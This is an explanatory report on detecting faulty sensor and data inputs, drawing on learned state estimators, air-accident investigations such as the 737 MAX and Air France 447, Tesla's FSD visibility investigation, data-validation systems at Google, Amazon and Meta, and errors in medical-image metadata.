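When engineers do not know the equations that connect their sensors, they can train a model on past data instead. *Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) notes that this removes the need for an explicit model but requires a large amount of historical data. In *Reconstruction-Based Diagnosis through Gödel-Regularized Virtual Observability*, Niggemann, Ehrhardt and Diedrich (2026) trained a neural network on data from normal operation, using physical knowledge to guide the training. Their system flags departures from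 the network's predictions and looks for the cause by comparing when each one began. The approach depends on fault-free training data. If a sensor already read 5% too high when the data were collected, the network would learn that error as normal behaviour.

A learned predictor takes readings from other sensors, which can also fail. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) tested six types of model that estimate one quantity from several sensors, such as heart rate from a wrist-worn device. They used nine datasets and corrupted one input sensor at a time in ten ways, including drift, constant offsets and stuck values. In at least one setting, every type of model did worse than a predictor that always gave the average from the training data. Three training methods made one of the neural networks more robust, but each made it less accurate on clean data.

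A large residual may therefore mean that the reading is sound and the prediction is bad. Telling this apart from a bad reading requires knowing which sensors each prediction uses. This is obvious for a simple equation, but in a neural network every input may affect the result. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) describes a compromise in which engineers first map which quantities depend on which others and use the map to choose the inputs for each residual. Neural networks then learn the exact relationships. Different faults can still produce different patterns of failed checks, as in the car example.

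The residual test also needs a correct variance, which many learned filters do not supply. KalmanNet, a widely studied design, uses a neural network to choose the gain directly. *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026) explains that KalmanNet never calculates the variance of the residual, so the test has nothing to divide by. Other designs estimate their uncertainty. *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025) adds a second network to do this, and *Unscented KalmanNet* (2026) penalises the filter during training when its stated variance does not match its actual errors.

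A wrong variance can make the test unreliable even when the predictions are good. If a model estimates the standard deviation of its residuals as 2 and the true figure is 4, the 1% threshold flags about 20% of sound readings. If it estimates 4 and the true figure is 2, the reading of 106 scores 2.25 and passes.

A badly chosen gain can also make the estimate worse with each reading. *Schur-Neural KF* (Kim, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prediction and the sensor both have a variance of 1. A learned gain of 2 would raise the variance of the estimate from 1 to 5, although a new reading should make the estimate more certain. The paper's filter learns its corrections in a form that makes such an increase impossible. In a simulation of a simple vehicle with faulty sensors, it had the fewest false alarms and caught the largest share of faults among the filters compared.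 The guarantee applies to the variance the filter calculates, which can still differ from its real errors. Developers can check for this by running the filter on sound data it has not seen before and confirming that the 1% threshold flags about 1% of the readings.

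## Accident investigations: unchecked readings and sensors that failed together

Several air accidents began with a wrong reading of the angle of attack, the angle between an aircraft's wing and the oncoming air. Raising the nose increases this angle and, up to a critical angle, the lift. Beyond that, the air no longer follows the upper surface of the wing, and the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. Software that protects an aircraft from stalling therefore needs a measurement of the angle.

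The usual sensor is a small vane on the side of the fuselage that turns to line up with the airflow. A bird can bend the vane, a repair shop can miscalibrate it, and ice can hold it still. In each case the sensor may keep sending plausible numbers, so the fault can go unnoticed. Airliners carry two or three of these sensors, but the extra ones help only if the software compares their readings and not too many are wrong at once.

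### The Boeing 737 MAX: two sensors, one in use

The Boeing 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but a flight-control function called MCAS originally used readings from only one. *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*, by the US aviation regulator (FAA, 2020), explains that Boeing added MCAS because of the MAX's engines, which are larger than those of the previous 737 and sit higher and farther forward. At high angles of attack, these engines made the control column feel lighter than US rules allow. MCAS restored the heavier feel by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

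On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. One of its sensors was a replacement, and nobody had noticed that an earlier repair had left it miscalibrated. If the unit that passes readings to the flight computers detects an electrical fault, such as a broken wire, it stops labelling the data as valid. Miscalibration is not an electrical fault, so a miscalibrated sensor's readings are still labelled valid. The FAA calls such data "valid erroneous".

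The falsely high angle triggered MCAS, which could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. The pilots could interrupt it with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS reset when they released the switches, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again if the reading was still high. Each command moved the stabiliser a fixed amount from its current position. After several commands, pulling back on the column was no longer enough to raise the nose.

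The aircraft had software to compare the two sensors. It was meant to show pilots an "AOA DISAGREE" message, but the message worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge. Even a working message would not have stopped MCAS, because MCAS did not use the comparison.

The crew was therefore the main safeguard. On the flight before the crash, the same aircraft had the same problem, and its pilots switched off the stabiliser motor and continued to their destination. The FAA concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the fault could deal with it. This was optimistic, because only one of the two crews had coped. In November 2018 the FAA ordered a revised emergency procedure as an interim measure. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, wrong data from one sensor again set off MCAS, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

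Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days. The redesign that the FAA approved in November 2020 changed much more than the number of sensors:

| | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors that MCAS uses | One | Both, and MCAS stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repeated commands | Possible each time the pilots released the trim switches | One per high-angle event |
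| Stabiliser movement | A fixed amount from any starting position | Stops while the pilots can still control the nose with the column |
| Disagreement message | Only with the optional gauge | On every aircraft |
| Calibration after a sensor repair | Error could go unnoticed | A final independent check |

The directive summarised in the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* required the new flight-control software and the disagreement alert. EASA, the European regulator, published its own conditions in its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* in January 2021.

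Boeing based the 5.5-degree limit on the sensors' tolerances and on normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. A lower limit would switch MCAS off even when both sensors were working properly. With the 5.5-degree limit, a 5-degree error in one sensor can go undetected, as can a large error that affects both sensors equally.

When the two sensors disagree, the software has no third reading to show which is right, so it uses neither. This is a reasonable choice for MCAS because acting on a wrong reading can be fatal, while losing the system does little harm. MCAS matters only in unusual manoeuvres such as a tight turn or an approach to a stall, and pilots don't need to do anything when an alert shows that it is off.

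The limit on stabiliser movement protects the aircraft even if the fault goes undetected. If both sensors gave the same false angle, MCAS could still activate, but the pilots would keep enough control to recover. Boeing also made the two flight computers monitor each other's stabiliser commands, because a fault inside a computer could move the stabiliser wrongly even when the sensors were correct.

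### Qantas 72: one bad unit out of three

With three sources, software can outvote a faulty one and keep working, but only if the voting is correct at every moment. On 7 October 2008, software on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, acted on data from a faulty source even though the other two were working correctly.

The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units, which turn sensor signals into figures such as speed and angle of attack, began to send brief false values, or spikes. Two minutes later, according to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the report of Australia's transport accident investigators, the flight computers responded to spikes in the angle of attack by pitching the aircraft down. The command lasted less than two seconds, the aviation news service FlightGlobal reported, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat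 belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. A weaker pitch-down followed nearly three minutes after the first.

According to a summary of the findings in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008*, the unit's built-in tests neither detected the spikes properly nor flagged the data as invalid. The remaining safeguard was the flight computers' filtering of angle-of-attack data, which the ATSB considered generally very effective. The ATSB, quoted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*, said the filter could not manage several spikes from one unit that were 1.2 seconds apart.

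Whether a filter blocks a false reading can depend on when the reading arrives. Suppose a simplified filter responds to a spike by holding the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then accepts the next reading without testing it. It blocks a single brief spike, but if a second spike arrives just as the 1.2 seconds run out, the software takes it as the true angle.

A plain median does not have this weakness, because a single wild value cannot move it outside the range of the two good readings, no matter when the spike occurs. Airbus redesigned its algorithm to have the same property. According to the ATSB's record of the safety issue, incorrect data from any one of the three units cannot affect the new algorithm.

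The ATSB knew of no other pitch-down from this cause in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. At that rate, a test programme of 10,000 hours would have about a 1 in 2,800 chance of encountering one. Engineers could realistically have found the flaw only by feeding the computers artificial spikes at many different intervals. They would first have had to think of spikes, which the unit manufacturer's analysis of possible failures did not include.

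### XL Airways Germany 888T: two frozen sensors

An algorithm that can ignore any one faulty source may fail when two are wrong. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan, France, for a check of its systems because XL Airways Germany was due to return it to its owner, Air New Zealand. Maintenance staff had earlier rinsed the aircraft without properly protecting its three angle-of-attack sensors. Water entered two of them and later froze, according to the aviation magazine AIN's *A320 accident crew did not notice jammed AOA probes* (2010). France's accident investigators, the BEA, found that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving while the aircraft was in level flight at about 32,000 feet.

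The true angle of attack barely changes in steady cruise, so a frozen vane is hard to tell from a working one. The difference matters when the aircraft slows down, because the wing then needs a larger angle to produce the same lift. The crew slowed the aircraft at low altitude to test its stall protection while two sensors were still stuck at their earlier angles.

Majority voting cannot cope with two of three sensors failing in the same way. If two sensors are stuck at 4 degrees and the third correctly rises to 15, both a vote and a median give about 4. The summary *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* states that the blocked sensors left the angle-of-attack protection inoperative. The crew kept slowing down, the protection did not act at the speed where they could have expected it, and the aircraft stalled. It fell into the Mediterranean, killing all seven people on board.

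The BEA also blamed the pilots for improvising the test procedures, which raised their workload so much that they failed to notice the jammed sensors. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the report also cited the pilots' lack of training and experience in flights of this kind.

Comparing the vanes with airspeed could have exposed the frozen pair. In steady level flight, lift equals weight, and lift is proportional to the square of the speed multiplied by a coefficient that rises with the angle of attack. If the speed falls by 30%, the coefficient must roughly double (1/0.7² ≈ 2), so with the flaps unchanged, the angle must increase considerably. Two vanes that stay still while the aircraft slows this much are inconsistent with the airspeed, while the moving third vane is consistent with it. A residual test like this could accept the minority reading, which a vote among the vanes cannot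 do.

Preventing the shared cause would have been simpler. The same rinse wetted both faulty sensors, and covering the sensors before rinsing would have protected all three. Staggered servicing, which the American ocean-sensor manual recommends, also makes such double faults less likely.

### Air France 447: a check that worked and a fallback that failed

Airspeed sensors can fail together too. An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. A blocked probe can make the aircraft appear much slower than it is.

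On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, flew into ice crystals over the Atlantic. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the speed on the left pilot's display fell rapidly from about 275 knots to 60, and that the speeds on the standby instrument and the right display fell moments later. The BEA, quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes and made the measured speeds temporarily inconsistent.

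Unlike the angle-of-attack faults on the A320, this fault was detected. Because the readings were inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to "alternate law", a mode with fewer automatic protections. Even without comparing probes, software could have rejected a drop in airspeed this large. Losing 215 knots in ten seconds, for example, would require a deceleration greater than the acceleration of free fall.

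Rejecting the readings did not provide a correct speed, however, and the computers returned control to the pilots when the aircraft was already flying near its performance limits. The captain had left two co-pilots at the controls. The BEA found that inappropriate control inputs then destabilised the flight path. Within a minute of the autopilot disconnecting, the aircraft was outside the conditions in which it could fly safely. All 228 people on board died.

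A fourth probe of the same design would have added little protection, because it would have been exposed to the same ice. A useful substitute has to determine speed another way. Satellite positions give speed over the ground, which can differ from airspeed by 100 knots in a strong wind, so they can expose a large error but not replace a precise reading. Engine power and the aircraft's attitude also predict its speed in level flight, and pilots can hold both steady until the probes recover.

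Refusing the input can therefore do little harm in one system and be dangerous in another. A 737 MAX can keep flying without MCAS, and its pilots need do nothing. When an A330 lost its airspeed readings, its pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude with little warning. A designer has to test the fallback as thoroughly as the check, including whether the people who take over have enough time and information.

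### Tesla: cameras that have to detect their own blindness

A central issue in a US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is how much time the driver has to take over. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes using only cameras to see the road, and the driver must supervise it. When Tesla began to move away from combining cameras with radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when poor visibility degraded the cameras' view and warn the driver.

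NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports the US road-safety regulator's findings from nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired visibility, such as glare, or gave no warning until just before impact. In its responses, Tesla described crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any point in the 15 seconds before it, so a last-second handover to the driver does not remove a crash from the total.

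A camera-only warning system has to judge the quality of its images from the images themselves. Low sun can blind several forward-facing cameras at once, and fog affects all of them, so agreement among cameras is weak evidence that the road is clear. Radar would be a more independent source because glare does not affect radio waves. Radar still might not have prevented the nine crashes, since that would depend on what it detected and how the software used it.

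Tesla told NHTSA that an updated warning system might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which suggests it would probably have made no difference to the other six. Tesla began work on the update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash happened. Tesla has also said publicly that a method called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation caused by glare.

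Outsiders can't easily check these claims. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked NHTSA to keep marked parts of its response secret, arguing that releasing them would cause substantial competitive harm. In July 2025 Tesla made a similar request to keep a presentation on photon counting confidential. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

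On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis. NHTSA estimates that the analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and it is also examining six more recent incidents. In July it sent Tesla a long list of questions, published as *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One question concerns a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title is suggestive but does not show what Tesla's engineers concluded.

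NHTSA also wants to know why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in a 2024 update, and whether it tested the effect on drivers. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers may also be slower to notice real ones. The investigation was still open in August 2026, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions.

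### How far the aircraft cases apply to learned models

None of the aircraft systems was a learned model; engineers wrote their rules by hand. MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do with the angle it received, and a neural network in its place would have received the same false angle. The findings about sensors therefore also apply to learned models. A second sensor is useless if the software doesn't use it, and one rinse or one cloud of ice crystals can disable several sensors whatever software reads them. Limits on what a system may do are useful for learned models too, because they restrict the damage even if nobody detects the bad input.

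The methods for setting thresholds transfer less well. Boeing could derive a threshold of 5.5 degrees from the known tolerances of two instruments that measure the same quantity. No such figure exists for two documents, or for an X-ray and its written report, which can differ in many ways while both are correct. A developer has to choose the threshold from examples, and that threshold may not suit inputs unlike them.

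A hand-written rule is also easier to repair and verify than a learned model. Airbus could redesign one algorithm and check that a fault in any one unit no longer affects it. A learned model may combine thousands of inputs, and one wrong input may make its answer only slightly worse, without an obvious failure like a sudden dive to prompt an investigation. But one faulty sensor can still badly degrade a model that uses many inputs. In the virtual-sensing experiments by Brandt and colleagues, corrupting a single input could make a learned predictor worse than a constant guess.

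Tesla's system is closer to the AI systems that hospitals and companies deploy. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the size of the datasets behind two versions of its visibility-checking software, and for the number of examples of fog, glare and airborne dust they contain. A learned model that judges whether images are good enough needs enough examples of these conditions in its training data. Otherwise the driving software and its check could both fail in the same unfamiliar conditions.

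### The faults that caused no accident

Accident investigators usually begin work after a check has failed. When a check catches a bad reading, the flight or journey continues and there is often no public report. Case reports can therefore show that a kind of failure is possible and how it happened, but not what share of faults a check catches.

Suppose one fleet has 1,000 sensor faults and its checks catch 999 of them, while another fleet has one fault and no checks. If every uncaught fault causes an accident, each fleet has one accident. The two investigation reports could look much alike, although the first fleet's checks prevented 999 accidents and the second fleet was lucky to have so few faults.

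The Lion Air aircraft's previous flight is an exception. Its crew contained the fault, and the details became widely known because the next flight crashed and investigators read the recorder. If a mechanic had replaced the sensor between the two flights, the episode might have remained an entry in a maintenance log. Other crews may have dealt with similar faults on other aircraft, but the crash reports do not give a number.

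Accident reports also omit most false alarms. They cannot show how often a 5.5-degree limit would switch MCAS off unnecessarily, or how many unnecessary warnings Tesla's drivers would receive if the software were more sensitive. NHTSA has asked Tesla for counts that would show this for its own system, including the number of correct alarms, false alarms, missed alarms and correct non-alarms for each version of the visibility check.

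## Records from company data pipelines

Companies that run models on large data flows check the inputs every day, and their engineers handle many faults that never lead to a public investigation. A few companies have published accounts of these checks.

An online shop's recommendation model might take past orders from one table, page views from a second, and delivery times from another team's service. Engineers call each input a feature, and it usually fills one column of a table. Some of Meta's models use tens of thousands of features, and the engineers responsible for a model often did not create its features.

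If the delivery team renames the column "delivery_days", the software that joins the tables may find nothing under the old name and fill in zeros, so the model treats every delivery as same-day. If the web team starts recording time in milliseconds instead of seconds, every value becomes 1,000 times larger. If the overnight job that updates the orders table fails, the model keeps using old orders. None of these faults raises an error, so the model keeps making predictions.

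Some common habits make these faults harder to detect. Biessmann, Golebiowski and colleagues explain in *Automated Data Validation in Machine Learning Systems* that engineers often store numbers as text because a text field accepts any value, which makes the pipeline less likely to break. Engineers also replace missing values with valid-looking ones, which pass the checks for missing data.

A fault in the data can also harm a model's predictions after it has been fixed, because many companies retrain their models on new data every few hours or days. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Facebook app update that breaks the sound. The news feed model's audio features would be wrong, so its predictions would get worse. A model retrained on that data would learn from the wrong values, then perform badly again once engineers fixed the sound.

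Before releasing a retrained model, engineers normally test it on examples they held back from training, which shows whether it has merely memorised its training data. This test is not an independent check on the data. The held-back examples come from the same period and probably share any fault in the training data, so a bad model can pass.

### Unity's losses in 2022

Unity Software makes tools for building video games and runs an advertising business for games. In Unity's *Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks* (2022), its chief executive, John Riccitiello, told investors that the company had lost the value of some of its training data, partly because it had taken in bad data from a large customer. A separate fault in Unity's platform had made its advertising tool, Audience Pinpointer, less accurate.

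Unity estimated the impact at about $110 million in 2022, or about 8% of the revenue it then expected for the year. This figure covers both faults, and Unity also listed delayed product launches among the effects. Unity did not say how much of the loss came from the customer's data.

Unity's advertising business slowed in February and March, but the company expected about 60% of the $110 million to fall in the second quarter, 30% in the third and 10% in the fourth. Engineers had to rebuild the data and retrain the models before revenue could recover. Riccitiello said the company had "built more for growth and less for resiliency", and promised new systems for monitoring, alerts and recovery. Unity did not describe what was wrong with the data, so outsiders cannot tell which check would have caught it.

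### Google's schemas

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck et al., 2019) describes a system Google built to catch such faults before they reach a model. It first calculates statistics for a batch of data and infers a schema, a description of what the data should look like. For each column, the schema records the type of value, how often a value must be present and, for some columns, which values are allowed. An engineer then reviews the schema, because any fault in the first batch could otherwise become part of it.

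The system compares each new batch with the schema. Suppose the schema for a "country" column allows "GB", and a new batch contains "UK". The system reports the unexpected value and suggests a change to the schema. If another team has started writing "UK" by mistake, the engineer should reject the suggestion and have the data fixed. If the new value is legitimate, the engineer should update the schema. A person must decide because the data alone do not show why the value changed. However, an engineer in a hurry may accept the suggestion without investigating, and the schema will then allow the fault in every later batch.

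The system also compares the training data with the data the model receives in use. These can differ because separate programs often calculate the same feature for training and for live use. For example, the training program might count a customer's purchases over 30 days and the live one over 7. The system can match individual records and compare their values, or compare the overall distributions.

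This comparison can find a mistake in either program, but not one in a table that both programs read.

Breck and colleagues reported that hundreds of teams at Google used the system, on several petabytes of data a day. An earlier Google paper, by Baylor and colleagues (2017), describes one such comparison, in which the Google Play team found a few features that were always present in the training data but always missing from the live logs. Correcting this raised the rate of app installations from the store's main page by 2% in a controlled trial on users. That is unusually good evidence that a check was useful, although it concerns only one fault.

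In its online machine-learning course, Google still advises engineers to write schemas and monitor differences between training and live data. Meta already used schema checks, but Shankar and colleagues found that the checks did not identify the company's model failures precisely enough.

### Amazon's unit tests for data

A unit test is a small automatic test that a programmer writes for one piece of code. In *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification*, Schelter, Lange and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to data at Amazon. Their system relies more on people to state what they expect than Google's, which starts by inferring the rules.

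In one example, a video-streaming company checks its viewing logs before using them. The tests require every record to have a customer number and every viewing to start before it ends. The system issues a warning if the number of new records is more than three standard deviations from the earlier average, and reports an error if it is more than four.

One test gets the number of films the company offers from a separate service, and fails if the logs contain more titles than that. This is a cross-check because the number comes from outside the logs. The test would catch a bug that split one film into several titles if this pushed the total above the number offered, but it would not detect two films with swapped names.

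Another test predicts one column from others, such as a customer's country from their postcode and city, and warns if the predictions become less accurate. On 845,000 fashion products, a simple model that predicted the brand from the product's name and other text scored 99.5% on a standard measure of accuracy. But the test would miss a wrong brand if the seller had entered it in both the name and the brand column.

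The system can also suggest tests. In one experiment it examined a tenth of the records for 5,180 Twitter users, and the researchers checked its suggestions against the rest. Most held, but it wrongly suggested that no two users had posted the same number of messages. A second model used the column's name and type to estimate that this rule had only a 2% chance of being valid, so the system could drop it. Another suggestion listed the allowed languages but left out rare ones such as Hungarian. That rule was still useful because it led the researchers to notice that the data contained both "en-gb" and "en-GB".

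When a test fails, the team that produces the data can stop publishing it. The software can also quarantine the data and notify engineers, according to *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* (2018), which describes the open-source version. Users told Schelter and colleagues that the tests reduced manual checking, but the paper does not report how many faults the tests caught or missed.

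### Too many alarms at Meta

Meta first encouraged engineers to set an alert for any feature whose share of non-missing values fell by more than 30%. The alerts were so often false that engineers silenced them. Some spent months adjusting the thresholds, and eventually they abandoned the method.

Much of the false-alarm problem comes from the number of columns. If a test wrongly flags 1% of sound columns each day, 20,000 columns produce 200 false alarms a day. Dividing the 1% rate by 20,000 would reduce this to one false alarm every 100 days, but the test would then miss many real faults. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) reports the same trade-off in simulated 30-day monitoring periods, where a similar correction greatly reduced false alarms but often made real changes harder to detect.

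Many genuine faults have little effect on a model's predictions. If an unimportant column goes blank, for example, accuracy usually stays about the same. Other faults set off many alarms at once, because several columns often come from the same record. Separate columns may show whether a user watched a video for at least one, two or five seconds, and one logging bug can corrupt all three. Three alarms from these columns are therefore not three independent pieces of evidence.

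Shankar and colleagues designed a system called GATE to deal with this. Each day, it summarises every column with six measures:

- the share of values that are not missing
- the mean
- the standard deviation
- the number of different values
- the share taken by the most common value
- how far the distribution has moved since the previous day

GATE then calculates how many standard deviations each measure is from its average over the previous seven days. Suppose a column is usually 95% complete, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If it is 80% complete today, it scores 15.

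Next, GATE uses about a month of summaries to group columns whose measures have tended to move together, and averages the scores within each group. If a bug affects all the viewing-time columns, their group's score rises sharply and the engineer receives a single alarm.

Averaging can also hide a fault. If one column in a group of 20 scores 15 and the others score about 0.8, the group's average is only about 1.5. Missing the fault does little harm if the other 19 columns give the model nearly the same information, but it could do serious harm if the model depends heavily on the broken column.

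Finally, GATE compares the day's group scores with those of each earlier day, leaving out days that engineers have marked as failures. It measures the average distance to the most similar days and raises an alarm if that distance is too large. A quiet Saturday can therefore match an earlier Saturday even if its scores are very different from Friday's. This step requires some history, and during the first week of use the alarms seemed almost random.

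GATE also shows which groups have changed most. In one case, engineers had spent several days trying to find out why a model's performance had dropped. The model had more than 10,000 features, and most had at least one unusual measure. The most unusual group contained many audio features, which pointed the engineers to a bug involving sound.

### The Instagram case study

Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on data from two Instagram pipelines in the summer of 2022. Each dataset covered about a month and had at least 20,000 features. Models used these features to predict whether a user would click on a recommended item.

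The baseline, a method Redyuk and colleagues published in 2021, also compares each day's summary with earlier ones, but it treats every column equally and does not adjust each measure for its recent history. The main metric was precision, the share of alarms that were correct, with the threshold set to catch 90% of failures. A second metric, average precision, combined the results across all thresholds.

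| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Share of days that counted as failures, under three increasingly strict definitions | 33%, 23%, 17% | 59%, 47%, 44% |
| Precision of the best new method, relative to the baseline | 2.9 times | 1.3 times |
| Average precision, relative to the baseline | 2.3 times | 0.9 times |

The paper's reported 2.1-fold gain is the average of a 2.9-fold gain on the first dataset and a 1.3-fold gain on the second. The first dataset is more typical of Meta's pipelines, most of which had relatively few failures. In the second, a system that raised an alarm every day would have been right 44% to 59% of the time, so there was less room to improve.

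Under the strictest definition, the first dataset had only about five failures, so a method had to catch all five to reach 90% recall. One false alarm would then lower its precision to 83%, and a second would lower it to 71%. A simpler test that compared whole distributions matched GATE's precision in some settings, but it was too slow for Meta's largest datasets.

The labels were based on the models' performance. A day counted as a failure if prediction error rose too far above its recent average, the predicted probabilities differed too much from actual behaviour, or clicks fell sharply. An engineer checked that the thresholds matched problems the team needed to fix. These labels are practical because Meta wants to know when bad data harm a model. But clicks can fall for other reasons, such as a major news event. The labels also miss faults that do too little damage to cross a threshold.

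Catching 90% of failures therefore means catching 90% of the performance drops that Meta's measures detected, not 90% of bad inputs. The study could not count faults that both GATE and the performance measures missed. Researchers could estimate that number by adding known faults to sound data and counting how many GATE missed.

The Google, Amazon and Meta papers describe systems in real use on very large datasets, but each company's engineers were reporting on their own work, and outsiders cannot examine most of the data. The papers are good evidence that certain faults occur and that engineers ignore noisy alarms, but they do not show what share of faults the checks catch.

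### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Newer publications have not filled this gap. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluated monitoring in a live system. Most of the 45 were industry sources, such as the websites of companies that sell monitoring tools.

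The review also found that software now does most of the detection and alerting, while people still do much of the work of setting up checks and investigating alarms. No source covered a whole system, from data preparation to the application that uses the model's output. A team may therefore see that predictions have changed but be unable to trace the change to the table that caused it.

Some tools now automate part of the setup. Version 0.64 of Feast, an open-source program for managing features, can calculate a baseline for each feature when an engineer registers it. Someone still has to check that the feature is sound at that point.

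Language models can also suggest rules that people have missed. Glock, Wöß and Hütter (2026), in *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs*, have a model examine a faulty record and then propose rules. Their system then filters out rules that do not run, are incorrect, apply too narrowly or repeat existing ones.

Tests written by a language model need filtering. In *A Multi-Layer Testing Framework for Automated Data Quality Assurance* (2026), a model wrote 25 tests, of which nine added useful coverage, four were duplicates and 12 added nothing. Together the tests performed as well as a rule set expanded by hand. However, the researchers judged the tests on the same faults the model had used to write them, so they would probably do worse on new faults. Commercial tools such as Soda and Great Expectations also offer AI help, but according to *A Model-Driven Pipeline for Data Quality Specification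 and Operationalization* (2026), people still have to turn requirements into working checks largely by hand.

A simple fault can still get through, as it did in an outage at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites. Cloudflare uses a model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model reads its list of features from a file that a database query rebuilds every five minutes. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions made the query return duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The model normally used about 60 features, but the new file contained more than the limit of 200 features.

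The bad file crashed the newer version of Cloudflare's software, and visitors to many websites saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots would also have blocked many real visitors. Good and bad files alternated while only part of the database had the new permissions, and engineers initially suspected an attack.

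Cloudflare's engineers restored most traffic in about three hours by going back to an earlier file. Software could have done this automatically by comparing each new file with the last good one and keeping the old one if the size had suddenly doubled. The 200-feature limit detected a problem, but the newer software had no safe way to respond. Cloudflare later said it would check files from its own systems as strictly as input from users.

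## Medical images: audits of wrong labels and clinics where images were refused

Hospital software also tends to trust files from its own systems. X-ray machines and scanners save images in a standard format called DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), which keeps a picture and its metadata in one file. Each item of metadata has a numbered tag. For example, tag (0008,0060) holds the type of machine, and (0020,0060) holds the side of the body. Other tags hold the patient's name and number, the body part, and the view (the direction the X-rays travelled through the patient).

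The machine fills in the tags for technical details, such as the number of rows of pixels. The patient's details usually come from a list of appointments, from which the radiographer picks a name. The body part often comes from the examination protocol, a stored group of settings that staff choose for each type of scan. Some tags are compulsory and others optional, and *Medical Image Data and Datasets in the Era of Machine Learning*, a white paper from a 2016 meeting, notes that fields may be blank or wrong in practice. These faults seldom stop a doctor from viewing the image, so hospitals have had little reason to fix them.

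Errors in an image's tags matter more when software uses the tags to decide what happens to the image. A hospital might send an image to its lung model if the tags read "X-ray", "chest" and "frontal". A hand X-ray can go to the lung model if its body part tag is wrong. If that tag is blank, a chest X-ray may not go to any model, and nobody may notice that a result is missing. A fracture in the left wrist can be recorded as one in the right if the side tag is wrong. If the radiographer picks the wrong name from the list, the correct model analyses the image, but the result goes to the wrong patient.

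### How often the tags are wrong

The figure of about 15% for wrong body-part tags comes from a small study of CT and MRI scanners, not X-ray machines. In *Quality of DICOM header information for image categorization*, Gueld, Kohnen and colleagues (2002) examined images from four scanners at Aachen University Hospital over four months, and again for a month a year later. Only one of the four scanners filled in the body-part tag.

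Staff often chose a protocol designed for another body part because it gave a better picture, and the protocol then filled in the tag, so most of the errors were not typing mistakes. Every image taken this way can carry the same error, so comparing the tags within one examination would not reveal it. The scanners dated from 1995 to 1999, which makes the 15% a weak guide to hospitals today, but the same error can happen wherever a protocol fills in the tag.

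Later audits are larger and use different reference standards. In *Effectiveness of Deep Learning Algorithms to Determine Laterality in Radiographs*, Filice and Frantz (2019) checked X-rays of nine parts of the arms and legs at MedStar Georgetown University Hospital in Washington. They compared the side tag with the lead marker (L or R) that staff place beside the limb to show in the image. For *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification*, two radiologists corrected the body-part labels at two hospitals.

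Li, Dapamede and colleagues used a trained classifier to find wrong view tags in almost 2.5 million chest X-rays at Emory University, because there were far too many to review by hand. They presented the results, *Systematic Detection and Correction of DICOM Label Discrepancies*, at the 2025 meeting of SIIM, a society for imaging informatics. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports on a different metadata field, the description of each series of images, which software can search for the view.

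| Audit | Sample | Information checked | Missing | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gueld and colleagues | 580 CT and MRI images, then 562 | Body part | On three of four scanners | 15.5%, then 15.3% |
| Filice and Frantz | 4,619 X-ray examinations | Side | 15% | 0.5% |
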